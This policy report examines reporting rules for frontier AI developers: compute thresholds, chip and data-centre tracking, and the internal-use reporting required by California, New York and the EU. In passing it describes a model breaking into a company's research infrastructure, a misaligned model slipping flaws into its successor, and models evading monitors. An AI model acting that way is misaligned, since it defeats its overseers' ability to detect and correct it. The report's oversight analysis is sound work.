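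The FACT Coalition's *Form PF Amendments to Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2022) argues that the form should also require advisers to find out and report who ultimately owns the money in their funds. Its main example is Concord Management, a New York firm that reportedly invested as much as $8 billion of Russian-linked money, some of it in US hedge funds. When the United States sanctioned Russian oligarchs in 2022, officials could not look up which funds held the oligarchs' money.

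The three financial shocks don't settle this dispute, but they suggest that the length of the form matters less than either side thinks. A longer form wouldn't have caught Archegos, which had no duty to file at all. The data on Treasury positions were already in the filings, and SVB's supervisors had more findings than they acted on. The Managed Funds Association cites the bank failures of 2023 as evidence that bank regulators had the tools they needed, but the failures show only that they had good tools for cleaning up afterwards. Its complaint about separate paperwork is stronger and also applies to AI, because a company is more likely to get a number right if it already uses that number to run its business.

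### What differs when the company builds AI

Capabilities can change a lot between two reports. Suppose a developer files on the same schedule as a large hedge fund adviser, 60 days after the end of each quarter. Just before the next filing arrives, the newest figures that the authority has are five months old. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will have grown in the meantime by a factor of

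2^(5 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2.6

An official would read about a model that can do 10 hours of skilled work while the company's staff used one that can do 26. The real gap could be much larger or close to zero, because progress inside a company jumps when it finishes a new model. Quarterly reports suit budgets and computing contracts, but an authority tracking capabilities would need to hear when a company finishes a model or starts using it.

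Financial authorities can also limit the damage after a warning fails. A central bank can lend to a troubled bank or buy bonds that nobody else wants, but no authority can recall a stolen AI model.

AI has no settled unit of risk, which makes companies hard to compare and warnings easy to ignore, because people can dispute the measure. Credit Suisse changed how it calculated one of its main risk figures in January 2020, and its staff came to distrust the results. When the figure for Archegos reached more than 25 times its limit, they could tell themselves that the number was wrong. AI companies change their tests far more often than banks change their risk models, so both a company and its regulator will usually have a defensible reason to doubt an unwelcome score.

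The small number of developers also creates problems. Supervisors could see that SVB was unusual by comparing it with other banks, but if one of six AI companies looks different from the rest, it may just be ahead. If a regulator published totals, as the SEC does for private funds, each company could subtract its own figures and make a good guess about its rivals. A government that depends on a few developers for its own work may also hesitate to upset one of them, as Credit Suisse hesitated to upset a valuable client.

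On balance, though, six AI developers are much easier to watch than thousands of funds. If each sent a weekly report, an AI authority would receive 312 a year, fewer than FinCEN gets in an hour. Giving each developer a team as large as the one that supervised SVB would take only about 120 people, although it would be difficult to find that many who understand frontier models. The authority could also require reports from each company by name and avoid an exemption like the one that covered Archegos. SVB's team had the time and access to find the bank's problems, but an AI authority would also need rules that set a deadline for developers to fix the problems it finds.

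## Reports on computing power

Regulators can compare debt across firms in dollars. The closest equivalent unit in AI is the arithmetic operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the number of these operations its developer used to train it. Training compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, but it is harder to hide than a test score because the operations run on physical chips, and a frontier model needs tens of thousands of them. Someone has to make, ship, house and cool those chips, and some leading developers rely on another company to do so.

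### How to estimate a training run

The estimate needs four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days:

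100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This run would pass 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, on its third day. It would pass 10^26, the threshold in California and New York, after 29 days.

Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a benchmark, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which would bring the total in the example to about 6 × 10^26 operations. A reporting form therefore has to specify how to count operations, or two companies could report figures that differ by a factor of two for identical runs.

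Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate from outside. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining at two Chinese developers. Across that range, the total for the example run varies from 1.2 to 2.7 × 10^26, so an estimate based on an exact chip count and known dates could still be wrong by more than a factor of two.

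### What governments have asked developers to report

The United States tried compute reporting first. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing very large models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to such companies in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent quarterly reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

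Under the proposal, a company would have to notify the Bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. It would also have to report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is the combined speed of the 100,000 chips in the example. The Bureau would then send questions about the training, the physical and digital security around it, who held the finished model, and the results of safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer and 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. Once it had reported a run, it would have to file for seven more quarters, even if it had nothing new to report.

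The reports would have been confidential. The Bureau expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

The six-month forecast was the best part of the design. A company that filed on 15 April and planned to start training in June would have given the Bureau about two months' notice. But if the company decided in late April to start a 90-day run on 1 May, its next notification would not have been due until 15 July. Even if the Bureau sent its questions that day, the answers might not have arrived until 14 August, two weeks after training ended.

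President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Bureau never finalized the rule. Congress has not replaced it. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the authority learns about computing power | When |
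|---|---|---|---|
| US survey, January 2024 | The government identifies a company as developing or planning a very large model | Current and planned training | Once |
| US proposed rule, September 2024 (never in force) | A run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Runs and clusters planned for the next six months | Every quarter, with answers to questions 30 days after the Bureau asks |
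| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model above 10^25 operations | That the model has passed the line or will pass it | Within two weeks of the company reaching the line or learning that it will |
| California's SB 53 | A company has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | No figure, because the line only decides which companies have other duties | Not applicable |

Of the rules now in force, the EU's notification duty could give the earliest warning. Using 100,000 chips for 90 days takes planning, so a company should know before it starts training a large model that it will pass 10^25 operations, and the two-week notification deadline should run from then. It is less certain whether the duty, like the rest of the Act, covers unreleased models. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, describe the safety requirements as applying to models deployed in the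 EU, while Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that a model the company never releases may still be covered.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, when California totals the computing power used to train a model, it includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". An internal model that staff keep training could therefore start below the threshold and cross it months later without anyone launching a new project.

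Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly in both the US and the EU. In 2024 the Bureau thought that virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and in October of that year the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts still knew of only a few such models. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expects around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's lower threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission had, however, listed a review for that year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). California's legislature anticipated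 the problem and required a state department to reassess the law's scope every year, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

An outdated compute threshold does less harm in an early warning system than in a law that imposes heavy duties on everyone above it. The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is growing much faster than the number of companies that can afford to train them, so the regulator would get longer reports from mostly the same companies.

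### Records that the developer does not control

Cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). These partners could report on their customers much as banks do, since they know how many chips each customer has, from what date and at what price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, so only a few companies would have to file reports.

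This works badly for Google, Meta and SpaceX, which own chips and also develop frontier models. The same parent company supplies both the cloud records and the developer's records, so a regulator cannot use one as an independent check on the other.

A sudden rise in chip sales could warn of a rise in computing capacity some months later. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts work between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. In one recent case, Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But Google both uses these chips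 and rents them out, so it isn't clear from the shipments which developer will get them. The totals are also estimates based on financial reports and analysts, because manufacturers often don't publish exact sales, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Export records cover a smaller part of the market in more detail. US companies need licences to send advanced chips to some countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences, can see who the intended buyer is. The records don't cover smuggled chips or sales inside the United States, where most frontier developers train their models.

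Data centre construction gives the longest warning of new computing power. A large AI data centre goes from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and satellites can photograph the site throughout. Analysts look for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and, above all, cooling equipment. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the size and number of the fans indicate how much power the chips can draw.

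At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. The method can also fail badly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no visible fans but can still hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its power estimates for individual sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with an uncertainty interval of 30 to 79 percent.

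A photograph also can't show who the tenant is. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists the site's power, chips and cost ($9 billion), but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". This is a serious gap for a regulator interested in a particular developer, though the regulator could fill it by asking the site's owner.

Satellite images are most useful where a regulator cannot ask a data centre's operator for information. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, which belongs to SpaceX. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one way to verify future international agreements on AI. That study also draws on Epoch AI's data, so a regulator using public estimates would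 depend largely on one research group.

### How well outsiders know each company's capacity

In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put numbers on the capacity of five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Estimated capacity, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
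| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Epoch AI bases its figure for OpenAI on the company's statement that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of power. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, that could run either about 1.3 million H100s or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which do much more computing per watt, to match 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI has both, and Epoch AI infers the proportions from Nvidia's sales. The 1.9-gigawatt figure is also uncertain, because it is rounded and might include cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment alone uses between about 1.4 and 2.3 gigawatts.

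There is a second method, which starts from what a company pays for cloud computing:

chips = yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI used the spending method to estimate Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2024. Spending of $3.58 billion a year, at $1.95 per H100-hour, gives about 209,000 H100 equivalents. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the power method gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents and the spending method gives a close 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two estimates differ by about a third.

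The 2025 figure for Anthropic is less certain. It comes mainly from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, or about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or a burst of growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch AI found independent support in the Amazon sites built for Anthropic, which probably held between 500,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents, and it widened the interval to allow for OpenAI's possible bias.

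These estimates came out more than eight months after the date they describe. OpenAI's computing capacity had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years, and at that rate it would grow to about 2.5 times its size in eight months. Outside estimates are good enough to catch a developer that declares a fifth of its real capacity, but they are too late and too rough to show what it is doing in the current month.

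### Comparing declared runs with total capacity

A regulator who had both a developer's declared training runs and its total capacity could subtract one from the other and ask about the remainder. It is easiest to do this in chip-days, since one chip running for a day is one chip-day however efficiently it works. Suppose a developer has a million chips and declares the 90-day run from the earlier example. It also says that half of its capacity went to serving customers, which was roughly OpenAI's share in 2025:

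| Use over 90 days | Chip-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 90 million | 100% |
| Serving customers | 45 million | 50% |
| The declared training run | 9 million | 10% |
| Remainder | 36 million | 40% |

The remainder is large enough for four more runs of the same size, but a large remainder is normal. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research spending on computing in 2024. The share was about 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, for generating training data and for models that the companies never released. The declared run in the example takes 20 percent of the research computing, which is within the range for these three companies.

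The size of the remainder proves little, so a regulator should ask specific questions about what is in it. What was the largest job that the company didn't declare, and how long did it run? Did it produce a model that staff now use? If the remainder grew by half since last quarter, which project grew? A company that keeps the job logs proposed by Dean and Larsen could answer these questions in an afternoon. How much of the remainder goes to running internal models is a question for reports on the use of those models.

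Outside estimates of the total, however, aren't precise enough for this comparison. Epoch AI's interval for Anthropic spans a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. If the million-chip figure has the same error and the other two figures stay fixed, the remainder could be anywhere from 10 million to 72 million chip-days, enough for anywhere from one to eight hidden runs. The subtraction would be worth doing only with counts from the cloud companies, or from the developer if it owns its chips.

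Job logs would be even more useful for checking whether a developer has paused training. OpenAI said in the summer of 2026 that it had paused some frontier training. Satellite images and electricity readings could not have confirmed this, because chips still need power and cooling when they switch from training a model to serving customers.

### Gaining capability without a bigger training run

The discussion so far has treated a large training run as the event to watch for, but developers have several ways to make models more capable, or to get more out of them, without one.

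A company could use 100,000 chips to run copies of an existing model that write code and plan experiments, and this would not count towards any threshold for training runs. Reinforcement learning falls between running a model and training one. The model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, so most of the computing goes on attempts, and utilisation is low. Outsiders know little about the exact figure, which Denain and Wu put at 5 to 20 percent in their main text and at 1 to 10 percent in an appendix. At 10 percent, the example cluster of 100,000 chips could spend 90 days on reinforcement learning and use only 7.8 × 10^25 operations. If pretraining had taken less than 2.2 × 10^25, the finished model would stay under California's threshold of 10^26 operations, though a threshold in chip-days would cover it.

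Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. OpenAI used to multiply its training compute by around 100 with each full generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how the company broke that pattern in 2025. A regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by compute that year would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Conversely, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any model before it, yet assessors didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

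These gains spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that it takes less than a year for a frontier capability to reach open models that run on a personal computer. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that needs 3.1 × 10^26 operations today would need about 10^26 in a year, and soon afterwards a developer could build it without crossing the state threshold. This is a bigger problem for controlling the spread of a capability than for noticing its first appearance, which is more likely to happen at a company with a very large fleet of chips.

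Chips are also improving, so computing capacity can grow faster than power use. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months, while the record for power has doubled every 10. If both trends hold for a year, the capacity record will rise 3.3-fold and the power record 2.3-fold, and a regulator who tracked only electricity would miss a good part of the growth in capacity.

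Distillation, or training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one, makes a developer's own compute figures especially misleading. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. MiniMax spent about $141 million on research computing over a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion, and a compute report from MiniMax would leave out whatever it had gained from Anthropic's spending. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax's spending pattern fits the idea that followers can skip costly experiments but Z.ai's doesn't, and they caution that three companies are too few to settle the question. Distillation within a single company is a greater concern for a regulator of internal models. A developer could train one enormous model, never release it, and use it to teach smaller ones that each fall below the threshold. Regulators should therefore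 ask on the reporting form which models supplied the training data.

Finally, a developer can split a training run between sites. The US proposal counted chips as one cluster only if data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second connected them. Two sites with 60,000 chips each would both have fallen under the cluster threshold if a slower line joined them, although together they could train a model faster than the 100,000 chips in the example. The company would still have had to declare the run itself, so the split would have helped only a company willing to break the rule. Most splits have an innocent cause, such as a site running out of power. But if the sites belong to different cloud companies, each company sees only its own part of the run, as each of Archegos's banks saw only its own trades, so somebody at the regulator has to add the parts together.

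### Compute reports as a starting date for tests

Much less is now publicly known about individual training runs than about data center buildings. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, puts a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 operations. That figure is a guess, but it is plausible because, on the assumptions of the first example, Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed such a run in 90 days with about a third of its chips.

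A mandatory report on computing power would replace guesses with a number and a date. It would not have shown that a model could find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. It also would not have revealed the model that broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, because a break-in uses very little computing power compared with a training run. Evidence of what a model can do has to come from tests, and evidence of what it did has to come from logs and people who were there.

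A regulator can use the date reported for a training run to decide when to start asking for test results. If a developer had to declare a 90-day run on the day it began, the regulator would have three months to agree on the tests, find evaluators and settle who sees the results before staff had a finished model to use. Companies often extend or restart runs, and they should have to send a new date when they do.

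## Reports on how companies use unreleased models

A regulator can estimate from a declared training run roughly when a new model will be ready, but not what staff will then do with it. They might test it for a month and shelve it, or set thousands of copies to work on its successor. California, New York and the EU already require large developers to report on internal use in some form, but a company can comply with the state laws by sending very little information.

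### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act copies most of this wording. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies instead write a Model Report on each model that must describe how they have used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

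| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company sends | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | A Model Report, with test results and a description of how the company uses the model |
| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts | When the company places the model on the market, with updates after material changes |
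| Who receives it | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what goes into a state summary. Both states define it as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

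This definition leaves out some of the most useful warnings. A company could argue that the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 didn't belong in a summary, because a human hacker who used a model to break a common cipher would be overseeing the attack. A company also doesn't have to report that AI has doubled the pace of its research, unless its own assessment links the faster pace to one of the three kinds of incident. The EU Code has a wider list, which Kodama and Chen summarise as weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

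### Who reads the summaries

California exempts the summaries from its public records law, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Kwon and Casper write that officials can pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause they cite covers only incident reports and employees' reports. Cal OES might therefore read an alarming summary and have no clear authority to share it with an agency such as the NSA. New York's office can send summaries to any other government body and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general.

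New York's exemption from its records law seems to contain a copying error. It refers to the section on transparency, like the California clause it is modelled on, but New York moved the duty to file summaries into the next section. A court would probably still protect the summaries because the Act describes the filing as confidential.

Both laws require officials to review incident reports from developers. Neither requires anyone to read the summaries.

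SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so a developer on the default schedule should have filed at least three summaries by now. The public knows almost nothing about them. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's page on the law, links to a secure filing portal but doesn't say how many summaries have been filed. The annual reports Cal OES must produce from January 2027 will cover only incidents. From 2028, New York's annual report may also include anything its office considers relevant to frontier model safety, possibly including totals or trends from the summaries.

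A developer that fails to file in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalty New York can seek for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. Bad publicity probably deters developers more than either penalty, but a missing confidential report won't attract any unless the state sues or someone discloses it.

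SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If such a contract required the developer to keep a capability secret, the developer could perhaps leave it out of its summary.

New York's office will be better placed than Cal OES to improve the reports, because it can add reporting requirements by regulation and developers must pay its running costs. It could replace the free-form summary with a fixed set of questions without a new law. SB 53 gives Cal OES no general power to add reporting requirements, though California may soon ask for more. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor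 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's choices in applying SB 53 will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Whether EU law covers internal models

The EU's Model Reports contain far more detail than the state summaries, but it isn't settled whether a company owes one for a model it never releases. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, set out the legal arguments in December 2025. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) finds four ways to read the Act as covering internal deployment:

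- The company puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU.
- It makes the system available for business use in the EU, including in its own business.
- Its staff in the EU use the system.
- People in the EU use the system's output, even if the system runs elsewhere.

The main obstacle is that the Act applies to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Apollo Research's answer relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, under which a model counts as placed on the market once the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can't do much with a bare model, so nearly every model a company uses internally for real work is part of such a system. But recitals guide the interpretation of EU law and aren't binding by themselves, and Apollo describes the matter as an open question.

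The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, so a company might say its internal model is a research tool. Apollo thinks this exemption is narrow, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, as EU chemicals law does. A model that simulates how a fruit fly walks would probably be exempt, while one that writes training code for the next commercial model probably wouldn't.

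Kwon and Casper accept most of this reasoning, but they also say that for models used only internally, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework, because Model Reports are due only when a model reaches the market. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if an internal model counts as placed on the market, the company owes a Model Report for it. Until a court or the European Commission decides the question, a cautious company will write the report, but a company that prefers secrecy can make a respectable argument that it doesn't have to.

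### Gaps in the reports

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changing systems, and regulators' dependence on what companies choose to tell them.

The scope is unclear partly because both state laws expect a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Having ten researchers try a model for a week probably doesn't count as extensive use, while using it to write most of the company's code surely does. Between those extremes, each company can decide for itself what counts. This is less of a problem for the quarterly summaries than Kwon and Casper imply, because the duty to provide them covers internal use of any extent.

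Companies treat internal use very differently. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asked developers whether outside testers had finished their safety tests before broad internal deployment. One company said they had, another said they finished afterwards, and another said they had finished only some of the tests beforehand. One company also said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. A regulator would want to know which company that was, but a summary of "any assessment" might not reveal it, since a company that does no assessments would have none to summarise. The law deals with this only indirectly, by requiring each large developer to publish a framework for handling internal risks and fining it if it doesn't follow that framework.

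When a model keeps changing, a large gain can go unreported because the company decides which changes matter. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model improving steadily at that pace gains about 4.5 percent a week. An engineer could honestly call each week's change minor, but 13 weeks of them add up to nearly 80 percent. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to compare a model with the version in their last report instead of last week's version.

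Regulators also have to trust the company's description, because the state laws require summaries, not the underlying test results. For example, an official who saw only the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report could not have noticed the weakness METR found in the argument for it.

Another approach is to let officials demand whatever they need. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). But according to Kwon and Casper, the bill would enforce this by banning the release of models whose developers don't comply. A company that never planned to release its model could ignore the ban.

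### How far a model can improve between reports

At the recent pace, a model's time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3 ÷ 3.6), or about 1.8, between quarterly reports. The table does the same calculation for other schedules, starting from the 27 hours that public models now reach:

| Time between reports | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
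| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

California's flexible schedule could therefore matter a great deal, because a company might decide that a six-month interval is reasonable and tell Cal OES so in writing. Neither state law specifies how recent the assessment must be, so the figures in a new summary could already be months old.

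These figures assume smooth progress, but progress inside a company comes in jumps. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. Suppose that a company files every 91 days and that the six weeks could begin on any day of the cycle. The chance that a filing falls within them is

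42 ÷ 91 ≈ 46%

More often than not, then, a regulator who relied on quarterly reports would learn of such a model when everyone else did.

Requiring a report whenever something important changes would help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a report after any significant change in internal use or after 90 days, whichever comes first. It acknowledges that nobody has yet defined a significant change. One possible definition is a 50 percent rise in time horizon since the last report. At the current pace, that rise would take about two months, and a company that finished a much better model would have to report it at once. The 90-day limit would still be needed because a company could give an existing model dangerous new permissions without improving the model's test scores.

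Frequent reports take up staff time, and a company that must report every change may start writing them carelessly. Charnock and colleagues mention a sensible remedy from the *Risk Reporting* standard, which is to base the length of a report on how much the risk has grown since the last one. If little has changed, the company can reaffirm its earlier argument in a page or two.

### What a better report would ask

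Charnock and colleagues suggest questions for developers about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The questions cover any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining its core systems, whether or not the public can also use it. This scope is sensible because a released model with access to the training code can do as much damage as an unreleased one.

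| Category | Sample question | What a change could warn of | Main cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as cyber offence? | A dangerous new skill, before release | Rivals learn of a new model early |
| Capabilities | What share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to internally deployed ones? | A shift towards automated research | Reveals research strategy and may speed up a race |
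| Usage | How long do models work without human steering? | Growing reliance on AI, and larger accidents | Reveals valuable working methods |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Oversight falling behind | Shows where nobody is checking |
| Safety mitigations | How has the company tested its monitoring? | Safeguards that a stronger model can evade | Helps attackers get round them |
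| Governance | Who has access, and which uses are forbidden? | Looser rules, or greater risk from insiders | Embarrasses a company with weak rules |

The most valuable question about capabilities is how the unreleased model differs from public ones. A company answering honestly in October 2026 would probably have mentioned cryptography, at least if its researchers had understood by then what they had found. Competitors could also learn from the answer that a strong new model exists, months before its release. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and publishing after a short delay. If a finding is as sensitive as the cryptographic one, the company should not publish the details at all, and the regulator would need to store the report as carefully as the company stores its own secrets.

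Charnock and colleagues also suggest reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of research and coding skill. These scores would add little by now, because both tests are hard to run reliably and the strongest models were already getting close to the maximum when they made the suggestion.

Figures on computing would be more useful if the company gave amounts as well as shares, since a share can't exceed 100 percent however much the work grows. The imaginary developer in the comparison of training runs with total capacity had 36 million chip-days left over in a quarter, equivalent to 400,000 chips running continuously. If the share of these used to run internal models rose from 10 to 50 percent, the company would go from using 40,000 chips for this to using 200,000, and it would probably be handing much more of its research to AI. Publishing that number might push rivals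 to do the same, which is a strong reason to include it only in a confidential report.

The question about human review probably gives the best early warning of all the questions on usage. If a company's experts used to check every change to the code that trains its models, and the amount of code grew eightfold, as it has per person at Anthropic, they could check only an eighth of the changes in the same time. A model that inserted a flaw into its successor would then have a good chance of getting it past them. The share of changes reviewed starts falling before anything goes wrong, and the company can calculate it from records it already keeps. The measure needs a careful definition of review, because a company could count a quick glance at an AI-written summary. Charnock and colleagues therefore also ask about the methods of review, and suggest that reports might later include the defects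 that reviewers find.

The questions on safety mitigations carry the greatest security risk. A detailed description of a company's monitors would help a thief, and it could help a misaligned model avoid them if the description ended up in its training data. General information about how a company trains its models to behave is much safer to publish. A list of safeguards is a weak warning sign because it seldom changes. Results from attempts to defeat the safeguards are more useful, since a monitor that caught 95 percent of one model's bad behaviour might catch only 70 percent of the next model's.

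Answers about governance also change slowly, but a change for the worse could be a sign of company distress. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use. If it allowed only six hours for a later, stronger model, a regulator should ask why. A regulator should also ask why if a company quietly removes a use from its forbidden list, such as letting a model start training runs without supervision. These answers contain few trade secrets. A more likely problem is that a company examines its own practices less closely because it would have to report what it found. Confidential reporting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the regulator might still act on the findings.

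Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with four questions that take companies little effort to answer: how internal models' capabilities differ from public ones, what safety mitigations are in place, how much human experts review, and which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond. These are good questions for deciding whether a company is careful, but the second and fourth are less useful for early warning, because mitigations and response plans can stay the same while the danger grows. An authority that could ask only four questions would do better to replace those two with questions about how much computing internal models use and how long they run without human steering.

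Under the reporting standard by Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, a company writes a single report that meets the requirements of California, New York and the EU and argues that its new model is safe to use internally. The company must write one whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model, and it can usually limit the report to its most capable or riskiest model. The standard treats harm as requiring three risk factors combined with at least one of two threats, one of which is a malicious insider. The company can therefore argue that the model is safe by showing that, for each threat, one of the factors is missing.

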